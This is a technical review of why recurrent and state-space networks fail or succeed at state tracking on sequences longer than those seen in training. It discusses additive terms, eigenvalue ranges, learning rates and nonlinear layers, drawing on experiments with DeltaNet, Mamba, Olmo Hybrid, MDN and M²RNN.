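Before running the main experiments, Howe predicted that networks with an additive term relied on it to fit the training sequences. If so, setting the term to zero after training should have ruined their accuracy even at the 32nd symbol. This did not happen in any of the 49 runs that had fitted the training length, so Howe withdrew the explanation. In 18 of the 20 runs on parity, S₄, A₅ and S₅ shown in the table, removing the term restored accuracy at the 512th symbol without retraining.

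The algebra of a linear RNN explains how this is possible. Writing R₁, R₂ and so on for each token's combined reflections, the state is a sum of two parts:

```
hₜ = Rₜ…R₂R₁h₀  +  (bₜ + Rₜbₜ₋₁ + RₜRₜ₋₁bₜ₋₂ + …)
```

The first part is the starting state, moved exactly as the inputs move the item, and its length never changes. The second part is the sum of the additive terms, which never fade because reflections preserve length. If each term has length 0.77 and they point in random directions, their sum has a typical length of about 4 after 32 steps and 17 after 512. The readout is linear, so it adds the scores from both parts. A trained network can therefore contain a correct tracker whose scores are outweighed by those of the second part.

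Howe suggests that the additive term grows because larger scores reduce the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With five possible answers, the loss is about 0.027 if the right one scores 5 points more than each of the others, and 0.0002 if it scores 10 points more. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after every answer is right. Additive terms can raise the scores by lengthening the state, which reflections can't do.

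Howe presents this account only as an interpretation, and it has a gap, because the readout's own weights could increase the scores without any change to the state. The optimizer, Adam, may also contribute. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so it can keep moving the additive weights even when their effect on the loss is tiny. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent, or with readout weights of a fixed size, would help separate these possibilities.

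Hidden trackers were also less common in networks with more reflections than they needed. On the parity task, with two or four reflections per token, setting the additive term to zero restored only one or two runs out of five. In the other runs, training had probably fitted the reflections to the additive term, so neither worked without the other.

Howe is the study's only author, and he tested one network design, with a 112-number state, and one optimizer. He recorded his predictions in advance, but in his own code repository rather than an outside registry. The 202 runs took about 53 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training made 40 passes through 4,000 sequences in batches of 512, which is only about 320 weight updates, so longer training might change the results. Still, the two versions differ in a single term, and the gap between them is so large that a lucky choice of seeds is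 unlikely to explain it.

### The additive term in other networks

Removing the additive term has mixed effects elsewhere. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* tested it in a one-layer complex diagonal network on two groups of 60 elements. One is commutative, and the other, the symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, is not. Training sequences had up to 90 symbols and test sequences up to 600. The table shows the accuracy of the best seed:

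| Network | Readout | Commutative group | Polygon symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, no additive term | linear | 100% | 8.35% |
| Diagonal, no additive term | nonlinear | 87.6% | 8.35% |
| Diagonal, with additive term | linear | 65.8% | 11.3% |
| Diagonal, with additive term | nonlinear | 81.7% | 61.0% |
| SD-SSM (dense), with additive term | linear | 100% | 100% |

On the commutative group, removing the additive term helped with either readout. On the polygon, the diagonal network could not learn even short sequences without the term, because diagonal matrices commute and only the additive term lets one layer respond to the order of its inputs. The term does not harm every design. With an additive term, the dense network SD-SSM generalized perfectly to both groups, and PD-SSM did so on several versions of S₅.

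The simplified AUSSM gives another, less controlled comparison, because it differs from the full version in more than the additive term. With two layers, it lasted longer than the full version on all six commutative tasks, but with one layer it did so on only two of them.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic studied bilinear networks, in which every entry of the transition matrix is a linear function of the input vector. They trained them on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 500. Without additive terms, the full bilinear network had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on modular addition, modular arithmetic and randomly generated automata, with up to 50 states. Adding the terms back made no difference. In a version restricted to rotations of the plane, however, additive terms reduced scaled accuracy on modular addition from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Howe's paper cites this work to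 support removing the additive term but omits the result for the full network.

The restricted network's results also vary between experiments. It scored 0 on addition modulo 3 in the main comparison, but 1 on the same task in the test of additive terms, when it ran without those terms. Networks with unrestricted 2 × 2 blocks, which can express the same rotations, scored 1 for every modulus in the main comparison. So although limiting a network to exact rotations guarantees stability, it doesn't necessarily make the right rotation easier to find.

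Additive terms can also do harm by erasing differences between states. Suppose that a number starts at 1 and a network multiplies it by −0.5 at every step:

```
no additive term:     1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625, …
additive term of 1:   1,  0.5, 0.75,  0.625, 0.6875, …
```

In the first sequence the sign keeps alternating, and occasionally rescaling the state stops it from becoming too small to store. The second sequence approaches 2/3 whatever number it starts from. Ebrahimi and Memisevic used this difference to solve parity with a network whose diagonal multipliers were random and never trained. A coordinate can track parity if its multiplier is positive for a zero and negative for a one, and in a wide network some coordinate almost certainly meets this condition. They trained only the readout, on two examples, and the network was then perfect on strings of 400 bits. With additive terms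 that depended on the input, it did little better than guessing. Contraction is therefore less damaging in a network without additive terms, as long as it shrinks the whole state equally and the network can rescale the state.

Language models can't drop the additive term, because it writes the content of the text into the state. Howe therefore proposes removing it as a diagnostic test, not as a way to train models.

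### How a tracker without error correction can last

Howe's 100% accuracy at 512 symbols is compatible with the theorem of Chung and colleagues that an exact linear tracker can't correct errors. Removing the additive term eliminates one source of new errors, but it can't let a network correct errors, because that term cancels out of the proof. Reflections keep an existing error the same size, so a tracker with very precise reflections can stay accurate over many symbols.

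Longer sequences require a more precise rotation. A rotation that counts modulo 3 has to be accurate to within 1.9 degrees for 32 steps, but to within about 0.12 degrees for 512. A network can therefore fit Howe's training sequences with a rotation that is far too inexact for the test sequences.

This may also help explain why Howe's networks failed to count modulo 3 but succeeded on S₅. All rotations of a plane commute, so a slightly wrong angle adds the same error at each step, and after 512 steps the total is 512 times the error of one step. In S₅, later permutations turn earlier errors in different directions, so many of them cancel, and the total would typically be only about 23 times the error of one step. Howe doesn't test this explanation. The networks also learned A₅, which has no swap among its input symbols, and this rules out his earlier idea that such a swap keeps the solution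 exact.

If errors cancel in this way, the networks for S₅ should still fail eventually. Their accuracy at 512 symbols shows that their transitions are very precise, but not that the networks would stay accurate at 100,000.

### States that training never reaches

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes a different cause, the unexplored states hypothesis. Training usually starts every sequence from a state of zeros and stops after a fixed number of tokens. The network therefore learns to read only the states that arise early in a sequence. If later states differ from these, it may handle them badly.

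In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the values in the state was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. A few parts of the state caused most of the increase. Longer training can also make the problem worse. A model with 85 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, handled longer text until it had been trained on more than 7.5 times the text that a common rule recommends for its size.

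Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested the hypothesis by training finished Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, from nonzero starting states. They then measured how well the models predicted text of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise of a fixed size | slightly better | still failed | still failed |
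| noise with the mean and spread of real final states | much better | much better | still failed |
| final state of an unrelated sequence | worked | worked | worked |
| final state of the previous part of the same text | worked | worked | worked |

The closer the starting states were to real ones, the better the remedy worked, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. The last two remedies did about equally well, so the models didn't need to train on continuous long texts. After 500 extra training steps, models trained on 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. On a retrieval task, the 780-million-parameter model, trained on 2,048-token examples with fitted noise, found a passkey in 256,000 tokens without error.

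Most of this evidence concerns text, which a model can often predict well by relying mainly on recent tokens. Using the final state of an unrelated sequence reduced the influence of distant tokens, but in parity these matter as much as recent ones. The remedy also helped less with exact memory. A small model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 symbols got 27% of the symbols right at length 300 without the remedy and 47% with it.

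An exact tracker for a group word problem uses a small set of vectors, and in Howe's tasks random sequences of 32 symbols are usually enough to visit all of them. After that, only a tracker that drifts can reach new states. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* suggests that the length of training sequences may matter little when training covers the whole set. It started each A₅ sequence from one of the 60 states, chosen at random, and gave the network that state. SD-SSM was 100% accurate on sequences of up to 500 symbols after training on sequences of 8, but its best accuracy was 31.5% after training on sequences of 4. The experiment didn't include a fixed start for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the random starts contributed.

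Howe argues against the hypothesis because his exactly initialized networks visited all the necessary states at the start of training and still lost the solution. This shows that good coverage at the start isn't enough. But once the additive term had grown, the state vector at step 512 was probably much longer than any from the first 32 steps, and training never penalized the resulting errors. Both explanations can therefore be right, since the additive term would create the unfamiliar states and short training sequences would leave the errors there uncorrected.

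### Learning rates and solutions that agree on short sequences

Short training sequences can also leave the choice of solution open. Suppose that a linear RNN with a fixed transition matrix trains on at most two inputs, and that the best prediction gives weight 1 to the latest input and 0.5 to the one before. Two networks might weight the inputs like this, from newest to oldest:

```
first network:    1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …
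second network:   1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, …
```

Two solutions can fit the training data equally well even when one uses an eigenvalue of 0.5 and the other combines eigenvalues of 0 and 2. But the second solution gives an input from ten steps ago a weight of 256.

In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) studied which of these solutions training reaches. They trained a network with a state of 128 numbers to predict the next output of a noisy linear system from sequences of 4, 8 or 16 steps. In this setting, all solutions with the lowest possible training error make the same predictions within the training length. Kamber and Parhi prove that the transition matrices of these solutions can still have any eigenvalues, as long as complex ones come in pairs.

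The learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, strongly affected how well the network worked on sequences longer than those used in training. With rates of 0.016 and 0.017, its errors on sequences of 10,000 steps stayed close to those of the best possible predictor. At larger rates, training entered a regime called the edge of stability, and every network trained in this regime failed beyond the training length. Among these networks, larger rates led to a larger spectral radius in the part of the state that affects predictions, and in many cases the errors grew exponentially.

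The edge of stability arises because gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that curves too sharply. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηc. If η = 0.1 and c = 25, this factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and ends up farther away. Only minima with curvature below 2/η, here 20, are stable, so larger learning rates push training towards flatter minima. Kamber and Parhi conjecture that minima with a larger spectral radius can be flatter, but they haven't proved it.

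They present their results as a challenge to the unexplored states hypothesis, since networks trained on sequences of the same length behaved very differently on longer ones. The results do show that training length alone doesn't determine this behavior. But a network whose state explodes also reaches states that didn't occur in training, so the learning rate may be one reason why such states arise.

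A norm limit of 1 would rule out the exploding solutions, whatever the learning rate. In Howe's networks, the reflections already fix the spectral radius at 1, so explosion can't directly explain their failure. Lower learning rates aren't always better. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a small Mamba-2 model generalized worse to long text when its learning rate took longer to reach its full value.

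### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test would train Howe's S₅ network with and without the additive term, and vary the starting states and the learning rate independently. In half of the runs, each training sequence would start from the final state of an earlier one, as in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's remedies. The correct answers would also have to continue from the earlier sequence, because its final state already encodes a position.

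| Result in networks with the additive term | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Continued sequences restore accuracy, and the additive term stays large | The readout had never learned to handle the later states. |
| Continued sequences restore accuracy, and the additive term shrinks | Short sequences had let the term grow unpunished. |
| A lower learning rate restores accuracy by itself | The training steps were too large. |
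| Only removing the term restores accuracy | The term misleads training even when long sequences reveal its errors. |

The same experiment could test the claim about errors. After training, one would add a small error to the state of the networks without the term and run them for 100,000 symbols. By the theorem of Chung and colleagues, the error should never fade. If the length at which the networks fail depends on how precisely they learned their reflections, they tracked the state accurately before only because the runs were too short for them to fail.

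## What language-model training shows

A model that can't track state fails the synthetic tasks described above, but it can still predict most words in ordinary text from grammar, nearby words and memorized facts. The value of state tracking for a language model therefore depends on how often real text requires it and on what the model gives up to get it. In the direct comparisons so far, widening the eigenvalue range from [0,1] to [-1,1] has changed overall results very little in either direction.

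As in the synthetic experiments, the clearest evidence about the range comes from ablations, which train the same model with and without one ingredient.

### The wider range on 100 billion tokens

Grazzi and colleagues compared the two eigenvalue ranges in DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters and in a Mamba model with 370 million. They trained each model with each range on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They chose FineWeb over a version filtered for educational content because it contains more code, and they expected state tracking to help with code. All the models trained stably without changing the learning rate. Perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse with the wider range throughout training.

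The table shows percent accuracy on standard tests, first with the range [0,1] and then with [-1,1]. The first row is the average over six reasoning and word-prediction tasks, including ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage). The last three rows show accuracy at finding information in a given text.

| Test | DeltaNet, 340 million | Mamba, 370 million | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion |
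|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tasks | 46.1 / 45.8 | 47.3 / 48.2 | 53.1 / 52.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 / 24.4 | 24.8 / 26.7 | 29.9 / 27.9 |
| HellaSwag | 45.1 / 44.6 | 48.4 / 47.8 | 56.2 / 55.8 |
| SWDE | 35.2 / 37.2 | 21.6 / 20.9 | 49.1 / 48.8 |
| SQuAD | 28.7 / 33.1 | 27.7 / 24.8 | 35.1 / 33.9 |
| FDA | 11.8 / 6.6 | 2.8 / 2.5 | 8.6 / 12.3 |

The averages fell slightly for both DeltaNet models and rose for Mamba. Many of the individual changes look like noise. In DeltaNet, the wider range raised the SQuAD score and lowered the FDA score at 340 million parameters, but did the opposite at 1.3 billion. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. No score on that test changed by more than 2 points.

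The results on code and mathematics fit the theory better. Grazzi and colleagues had expected gains in both areas because of their link to state tracking, and both DeltaNet models had lower perplexity with the wider range on program code and hard competition problems. They also did slightly better on general text and slightly worse on trivia questions, which depend on memorized facts. But Mamba's perplexity on code and mathematics got worse. This is plausible, since real diagonal networks like Mamba gain much less expressivity from negative eigenvalues than DeltaNet does. However, the comparison has no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two designs is due to chance.

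Grazzi and colleagues suggest that the larger DeltaNet may need more than 100 billion tokens to fully use its extra expressivity. They also suspect a basic trade-off between state tracking and recall.

### What a larger β does to stored values

The update rule of DeltaNet suggests why there might be such a trade-off. Suppose that the layer has stored the value u under some key, and a token arrives with the same key and a new value v. The update changes the stored value to

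```
u + β(v − u)
```

With β = 1, the new value v replaces the old value u exactly. With β = 2, the result is 2v − u, which overshoots v. If the layer had stored 3 and the new value is 5, it now stores 7. State tracking requires this overshoot, although it is useless for looking up the latest value. With v = ½, the update turns u into 1 − u, which is the parity counter.

The wider range also makes exact replacement slightly harder to reach. DeltaNet computes β with a sigmoid, which levels off near 0 and 1. In the original version, the layer can approach β = 1 with any very large input to the sigmoid, and the exact size hardly matters. In the wider version, β is twice the sigmoid, so replacement requires a sigmoid of exactly ½, where the curve is steepest and β is most sensitive to the input. The same applies to Mamba, where the multiplier changes from s to 2s − 1. The original network can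 erase a coordinate by pushing s towards 0. The wider version has to set s to ½, because pushing s towards 0 flips the sign of the old content. Grazzi and colleagues don't test whether this explains Mamba's higher perplexity on code and mathematics.

### Training algorithms that rely on positive multipliers

Some designs can't adopt negative eigenvalues so easily, because their training algorithms multiply long runs of numbers by adding logarithms. Suppose a gate multiplies the state by 0.4 at each of 128 tokens. The product of all 128 multipliers is about 10⁻⁵¹, which 32-bit floating point rounds to zero. The product of the first 120 also rounds to zero. To find how much of the state at token 120 survives until token 128, the algorithm would divide the first product by the second, which gives 0/0. With logarithms, it subtracts −110.0 from −117.3 and gets −7.3, the logarithm of the correct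 answer, about 0.0007.

Mamba-2 and GLA both compute products of multipliers by adding their logarithms, but negative numbers have no real logarithm. Grazzi and colleagues point out that an algorithm could add the logarithms of the absolute values and track the signs separately. The sign of the product depends on whether the number of negative multipliers is odd or even, so the training algorithm would have to compute parity itself, which is easy for ordinary code but takes extra time. Early tests of the wider range on GLA's chunked algorithm gave worse results, and Grazzi and colleagues left the design out of their main experiments.

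DeltaNet doesn't have this problem. Doubling β needs only a small change to the model's code and none to its optimized GPU program. The original Mamba uses a parallel scan that multiplies the numbers directly. Its GPU program needed changes, but they didn't make it slower.

### More factors per token and the role of forgetting

In their paper on DeltaProduct, Siems and colleagues also trained language models with one, two or three Householder factors per token. Models with more factors did better on texts longer than those in training, and the largest improvement came from adding the second factor.

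To find out why, Siems and colleagues measured the effective rank of the state, which indicates how many directions the state's content is spread over. If the state matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in their sum, then

```
effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)
```

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If the values are instead 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the matrix still has four independent directions, but its effective rank is about 2.2.

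In some of DeltaNet's heads, the effective rank kept growing beyond the training length, so the state filled up with old content. In DeltaProduct and the gated models, many heads stored new content at the start of a document and then gradually lost it. Siems and colleagues suggest that extra factors help by speeding up forgetting. Clearing a state with n directions takes n projections, which requires at least n tokens in DeltaNet but only about n/3 with three factors per token. Adding a gate improved DeltaProduct further. Contraction helps in this setting because much of the information in text stops being relevant.

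Extra factors also add computation and allow both rotations and faster erasure, so the improvement with length is not in itself evidence that the language models used the additional state tracking.

### Olmo Hybrid

The largest model here with the wider eigenvalue range is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters. Three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with β up to 2, and the rest use ordinary attention. The paper *Olmo Hybrid* compares the model with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size from the same institute. Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the last few thousand tokens, in place of the Gated DeltaNet layers.

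After training on about 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on most tests. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, after 49% fewer tokens. It also trained more smoothly. Jumps in gradient size of at least six standard deviations above or below the recent average became more frequent as Olmo 3's training went on, but stayed rare and steady in the hybrid. Negative eigenvalues therefore don't rule out stable training at this scale.

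The gains weren't concentrated in the areas where state tracking should matter most. After the main training stage, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6) and on a separate set of programming problems (2.9 against 6.3). Further training on selected data brought the two models almost level on both code tests.

The two training runs also differed in more than architecture, since the hybrid used a better mix of data and a different learning-rate schedule. On RULER, a test of long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. More than half of that gain came from a new method of preparing the model for long texts, because the hybrid scored 76.9 when prepared with Olmo 3's method.

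### Where the gains come from

*Olmo Hybrid* also reports controlled experiments at seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, all with the same data and training settings. The table shows the results for the two largest sizes on texts from mathematics, code and general questions. The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

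| Model | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet [0,1] | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet [-1,1] | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet [0,1] with attention | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Gated DeltaNet [-1,1] with attention | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The hybrid's advantage over the transformer is just as large without negative eigenvalues, so they can't be its cause. Among models without attention, those that allowed negative eigenvalues did slightly worse at six of the seven sizes. Among models with attention, they did better at four sizes and worse at three. The developers repeated both comparisons without the output gate, which scales what each recurrent layer passes on. Across all 28 comparisons, the models that allowed negative eigenvalues did better in 13, about what chance would give.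 Most of the differences are within 0.01 bits per byte.

Recurrence in general doesn't explain the gains either. Mamba-2 did worse than the transformer at both sizes in the table, and at 1 billion parameters it still trailed with attention layers added. Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer even without attention. The obvious difference is that Gated DeltaNet can replace the value stored under one key without disturbing the rest, while Mamba-2 can only decay its whole state. The developers didn't test separately whether this difference explains the results, and models of the same nominal size also differ somewhat in actual parameter count.

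Mixing attention into Gated DeltaNet gives a further gain of 0.005 to 0.008 bits per byte at these sizes. The paper also fits a formula that predicts the loss from a model's size and its number of training tokens, D. One term has the form B/D⁰·²², where a smaller B means the model learns more from the same data. B was 94.9 for the transformer, 90.8 for Gated DeltaNet and 83.7 for the hybrid. Only the hybrid's value was clearly lower than the transformer's, given the statistical uncertainty. If the rest of the formula were the same, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same value of this term.

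These experiments also weaken the idea that the wider range only needs more training to help. Each model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio used for the larger DeltaNet in Grazzi and colleagues' experiment, and the wider range still made no clear difference.

### Why an average can hide state tracking

The result is surprising because the range matters a lot in *Olmo Hybrid*'s own synthetic tests. After 128 changes to a program's variables, a hybrid with the wider range always gave the right value, while one with the narrower range did so 36% of the time.

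The paper also gives a theoretical reason why a more expressive network should model language better. It treats predicting text as a large collection of small tasks, where each token depends on one task. If a network can express a task exactly, it needs only a few parameters and examples to learn it. Otherwise it may have to store many separate cases, which takes more of both. So a network that can express more of the tasks should reach a lower loss with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. The paper acknowledges that the comparison of eigenvalue ranges is "in potential disagreement with theory". It suggests that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage over transformers, or may be more expressive than they are even with positive eigenvalues.

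The wider range may also have a real benefit that is too small to see in these averages. For a rough estimate, suppose that one token in a thousand requires state tracking that only the wider range allows, and that the model saves 2 bits on each such token. The average saving is then 0.002 bits per token, or 0.0005 bits per byte at about four bytes per token. This is several times smaller than the typical difference between the two ranges in the table, but the benefit could still be important for someone who uses the model to follow a program.

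A better test would score only the tokens that depend on a changing state. Grazzi and colleagues measured perplexity on code, which comes closer to this than an overall average does, but most tokens in a program file don't depend on tracking the values of its variables either.

### Complex eigenvalues from momentum

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDN*, went beyond the range [0,1] in a different way, by adding momentum to DeltaNet's update. That update is one step of gradient descent, which moves the stored value towards the new one to reduce the squared difference between them. With momentum, which is often used when training neural networks, each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones. Momentum DeltaNet, or MDN, applies it inside the layer.

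MDN keeps a second matrix of the same size as the state to hold the momentum. For a single stored value u with momentum m, a token with the same key and a new value v has this effect:

```
m ← μm + η(αu − v)
u ← αu − βm
```

Here α is the gate that fades old content, μ sets how much momentum survives, and β and η set the step size. With μ = 0 and η = 1, this is ordinary Gated DeltaNet. Substituting the first line into the second shows that the pair (u, m) follows a linear recurrence with the transition matrix

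```
| α(1 − βη)   −βμ |
| αη           μ  |
```

The product of its two eigenvalues is the determinant, αμ. If they form a complex pair, each has an absolute value of √(αμ), which is below 1 because α and μ are, so the pair (u, m) oscillates while it shrinks. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.1, μ = 0.9 and η = 1, the eigenvalues have an absolute value of 0.9 and an angle of about 18 degrees.

Without further limits on the coefficients, training could fail, with values becoming NaN ("not a number"). Huang and colleagues attribute this to eigenvalues with negative real parts, which make the state and its momentum oppose each other and can temporarily amplify the state even if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. For example, with α = 0.99, β = 0.9, μ = 0.5 and η = 2, the eigenvalues have an absolute value of only 0.70, but the norm is 2.2, meaning a single step can stretch the pair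 (u, m) by that factor. The norm depends on the units used for momentum, but no choice of units brings it below 1.6.

Their remedy is to set upper limits on α and β that add up to 1, and a lower limit on μ. The table shows what happened when they removed one ingredient at a time from a model with 400 million parameters:

| Version | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Average, reasoning tasks | Average, retrieval tasks |
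|---|---|---|---|
| Full MDN | 41.6 | 49.4% | 26.8% |
| No momentum | 47.0 | 49.3% | 20.1% |
| No upper limit on β | 42.7 | 48.9% | 26.4% |
| No upper limit on α | training diverged | | |
| No lower limit on μ | training diverged | | |

The failures are consistent with their explanation. The matrix has a complex pair of eigenvalues with negative real part only if α(βη − 1) is greater than μ. An upper limit on α and a lower limit on μ both make this less likely, but they don't amount to a limit on the norm. The earlier example with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 respects both limits, but one step can still stretch the combined vector of state and momentum by a factor of 1.4 if the two are weighted equally.

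The remedy also conflicts with what state tracking requires. It aims to keep the real part of every eigenvalue positive, which means an angle below 90 degrees. An exact parity counter requires the eigenvalue −1, at 180 degrees, and a rotation that counts modulo 3 requires 120 degrees. All of MDN's complex eigenvalues also shrink the state, so they are not the ones used in the constructions for parity and counting modulo 3.

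Momentum raised the average retrieval score by almost 7 points. But it also doubles the memory in each layer, and Huang and colleagues didn't test a model that had the second matrix but was limited to real eigenvalues. The gain may therefore come from the extra memory, smoother updates or the oscillations.

Comparisons of whole models are less favorable. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, MDN averaged 36.1% on retrieval, compared with 32.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 35.3% for Comba, a related design without momentum. A transformer scored 40.6%. In smaller models with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, MDN scored 33.8%, between Gated DeltaNet's 33.4% and Comba's 34.7%. Attention seems to supply most of the recall that momentum had added. The comparisons include neither Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 nor Mamba-3, another recent design with complex eigenvalues,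 so they can't show which kind of eigenvalue is more useful for text.

### The ranges in released models

Despite the results on state tracking, most developers of large recurrent models have kept eigenvalues positive. *Olmo Hybrid* notes that it uses the wider range, unlike Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear. The ranges for other models in the table follow from the designs of their recurrent layers.

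| Model | Recurrent layers | Eigenvalue range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 0 to 1 |
| Kimi Linear | Gated DeltaNet with a separate gate for each coordinate | 0 to 1 |
| Nemotron-H, Nemotron 3 Nano and Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 | 0 to 1 |
| RWKV-7 | diagonal plus a low-rank correction | about −0.45 to 1 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 | −1 to 1 |

Kimi Linear's transition matrix is diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ), where α is now a list of gates. Like RWKV-7's, this matrix is generally not symmetric, but it is a product of two matrices whose norms are at most 1, so its norm is also at most 1. This would still hold if β went up to 2, so Kimi Linear could allow that wider range of β without losing the stability guarantee.

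Peng and colleagues wrote that they set their limit for RWKV-7 because of instability in training. *Olmo Hybrid* gives no reason for the choices made in the Qwen models or Kimi Linear. The use of logarithms in training is a practical obstacle for models with Mamba-2 layers, but not for Gated DeltaNet, where only β has to change and the gate stays positive. Even there, a developer who judges designs by average loss would have little reason to change β, because the measured differences are small and don't consistently favor either range.

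### Rounding errors when the model writes

After the developers of Olmo Hybrid fine-tuned it to reason at length and follow instructions, its test scores fell sharply when it generated text under some settings of the software that runs it. The scores recovered when the developers turned off a compiler that speeds up the computation, or when they left it on but stored the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers. They conclude that part of the problem was repeated rounding of the state to fewer bits. The compiler changes results only slightly, but in a recurrent layer each small change carries over to the next token.

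The first remedy, turning the compiler off, cut the model's speed from 3,077 to 1,565 tokens per second for outputs of about 4,000 tokens on a machine with eight graphics cards. Olmo 3 needed the same setting but slowed down much less.

A wider eigenvalue range could make these rounding errors last longer, because a reflection preserves an error that a projection would erase. But the developers didn't repeat the test with positive eigenvalues, and a layer with the narrower range can also carry rounding errors over many tokens when its gate is close to 1.

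## What nonlinear recurrences add, and the stability they need

A nonlinear update can shrink an error without shrinking the differences between the states a network has to tell apart, which a linear update can't do. This is why the tanh and state-gated networks of Chung and colleagues stayed accurate where most linear ones failed. Error correction also requires relaxing the norm constraint, because a nonlinear network with a norm limit of 1 everywhere can't correct errors either.

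### Two stable points

The tanh parity tracker described earlier stores a single number h and applies h → tanh(2h) when it reads a zero. The table follows h → tanh(wh) for six steps, with w = 2 and with a smaller weight of 0.9:

| Step | w = 2 | w = 2 | w = 2 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.197 | −0.197 | 0.422 | −0.422 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.362 | −0.362 |
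| 3 | 0.949 | 0.636 | −0.636 | 0.315 | −0.315 |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.854 | −0.854 | 0.276 | −0.276 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.936 | −0.936 | 0.244 | −0.244 |
| 6 | 0.957 | 0.954 | −0.954 | 0.216 | −0.216 |

With w = 2, every positive starting value converges to about 0.957 and every negative one to about −0.957. The update removes an error unless it pushes the state across zero, in which case the state settles at the other point and the error becomes permanent. With w = 0.9, the slope never exceeds 0.9, so the state decays towards zero from both starting values.

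This need for a slope above 1 is general. If an update leaves two states p and q unchanged, the distance between them stays the same, so the update's average slope between them is exactly 1. If the update also shrinks errors near p and near q, its slope is below 1 there, so it must be above 1 somewhere in between. The same argument works for a state with many coordinates, where the local slope is a matrix called the Jacobian. A linear RNN's Jacobian is its transition matrix, which is the same at every state. A network that corrects errors must therefore be nonlinear and must expand distances somewhere between its states.

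### The M²RNN layer

*M²RNN* brings this kind of update to language models. Each head of its layer keeps a matrix H as its state and updates it in two steps:

```
Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)
Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ
```

The key k, the value v and the gate f, which lies between 0 and 1, depend on the current token. The matrix W is the same for every token, which would severely restrict a linear RNN. But here the input acts inside the tanh, so it also changes the tanh's slope. When the input to an entry is large, the tanh is nearly flat and the old state hardly affects its output. If f is 0 and the layer uses only one row of its state, it becomes an ordinary tanh RNN, which can recognize every regular language.

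The layer doesn't limit the norm of W. Tanh keeps every entry of Z between −1 and 1, and H is a weighted average of the old state and Z, so a state that starts at zero can't explode. Gradients can still explode because they pass through W at every step of backpropagation, so training clips the gradient of the state at each step. In a linear RNN, one norm limit controls both the state and its gradients.

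In the S₃ test described earlier, M²RNN and the GRU, an older gated nonlinear network, stayed accurate throughout. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256, twice the training length, but got worse beyond that. Gated DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range didn't learn the task. The paper doesn't test any harder groups.

For language, it compares models with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token, after training on 100 billion tokens. The hybrids have one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers.

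| Model | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Average, ten benchmarks | Average, retrieval | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 65.2% | 41.8% | 22.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 64.3% | 42.2% | 25.0 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 64.4% | 25.2% | 19.4 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 65.2% | 37.9% | 23.4 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 13.10 | 65.0% | 55.1% | 18.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 13.51 | 64.6% | 51.4% | 23.1 |
| M²RNN hybrid | 13.00 | 65.6% | 55.6% | 24.6 |
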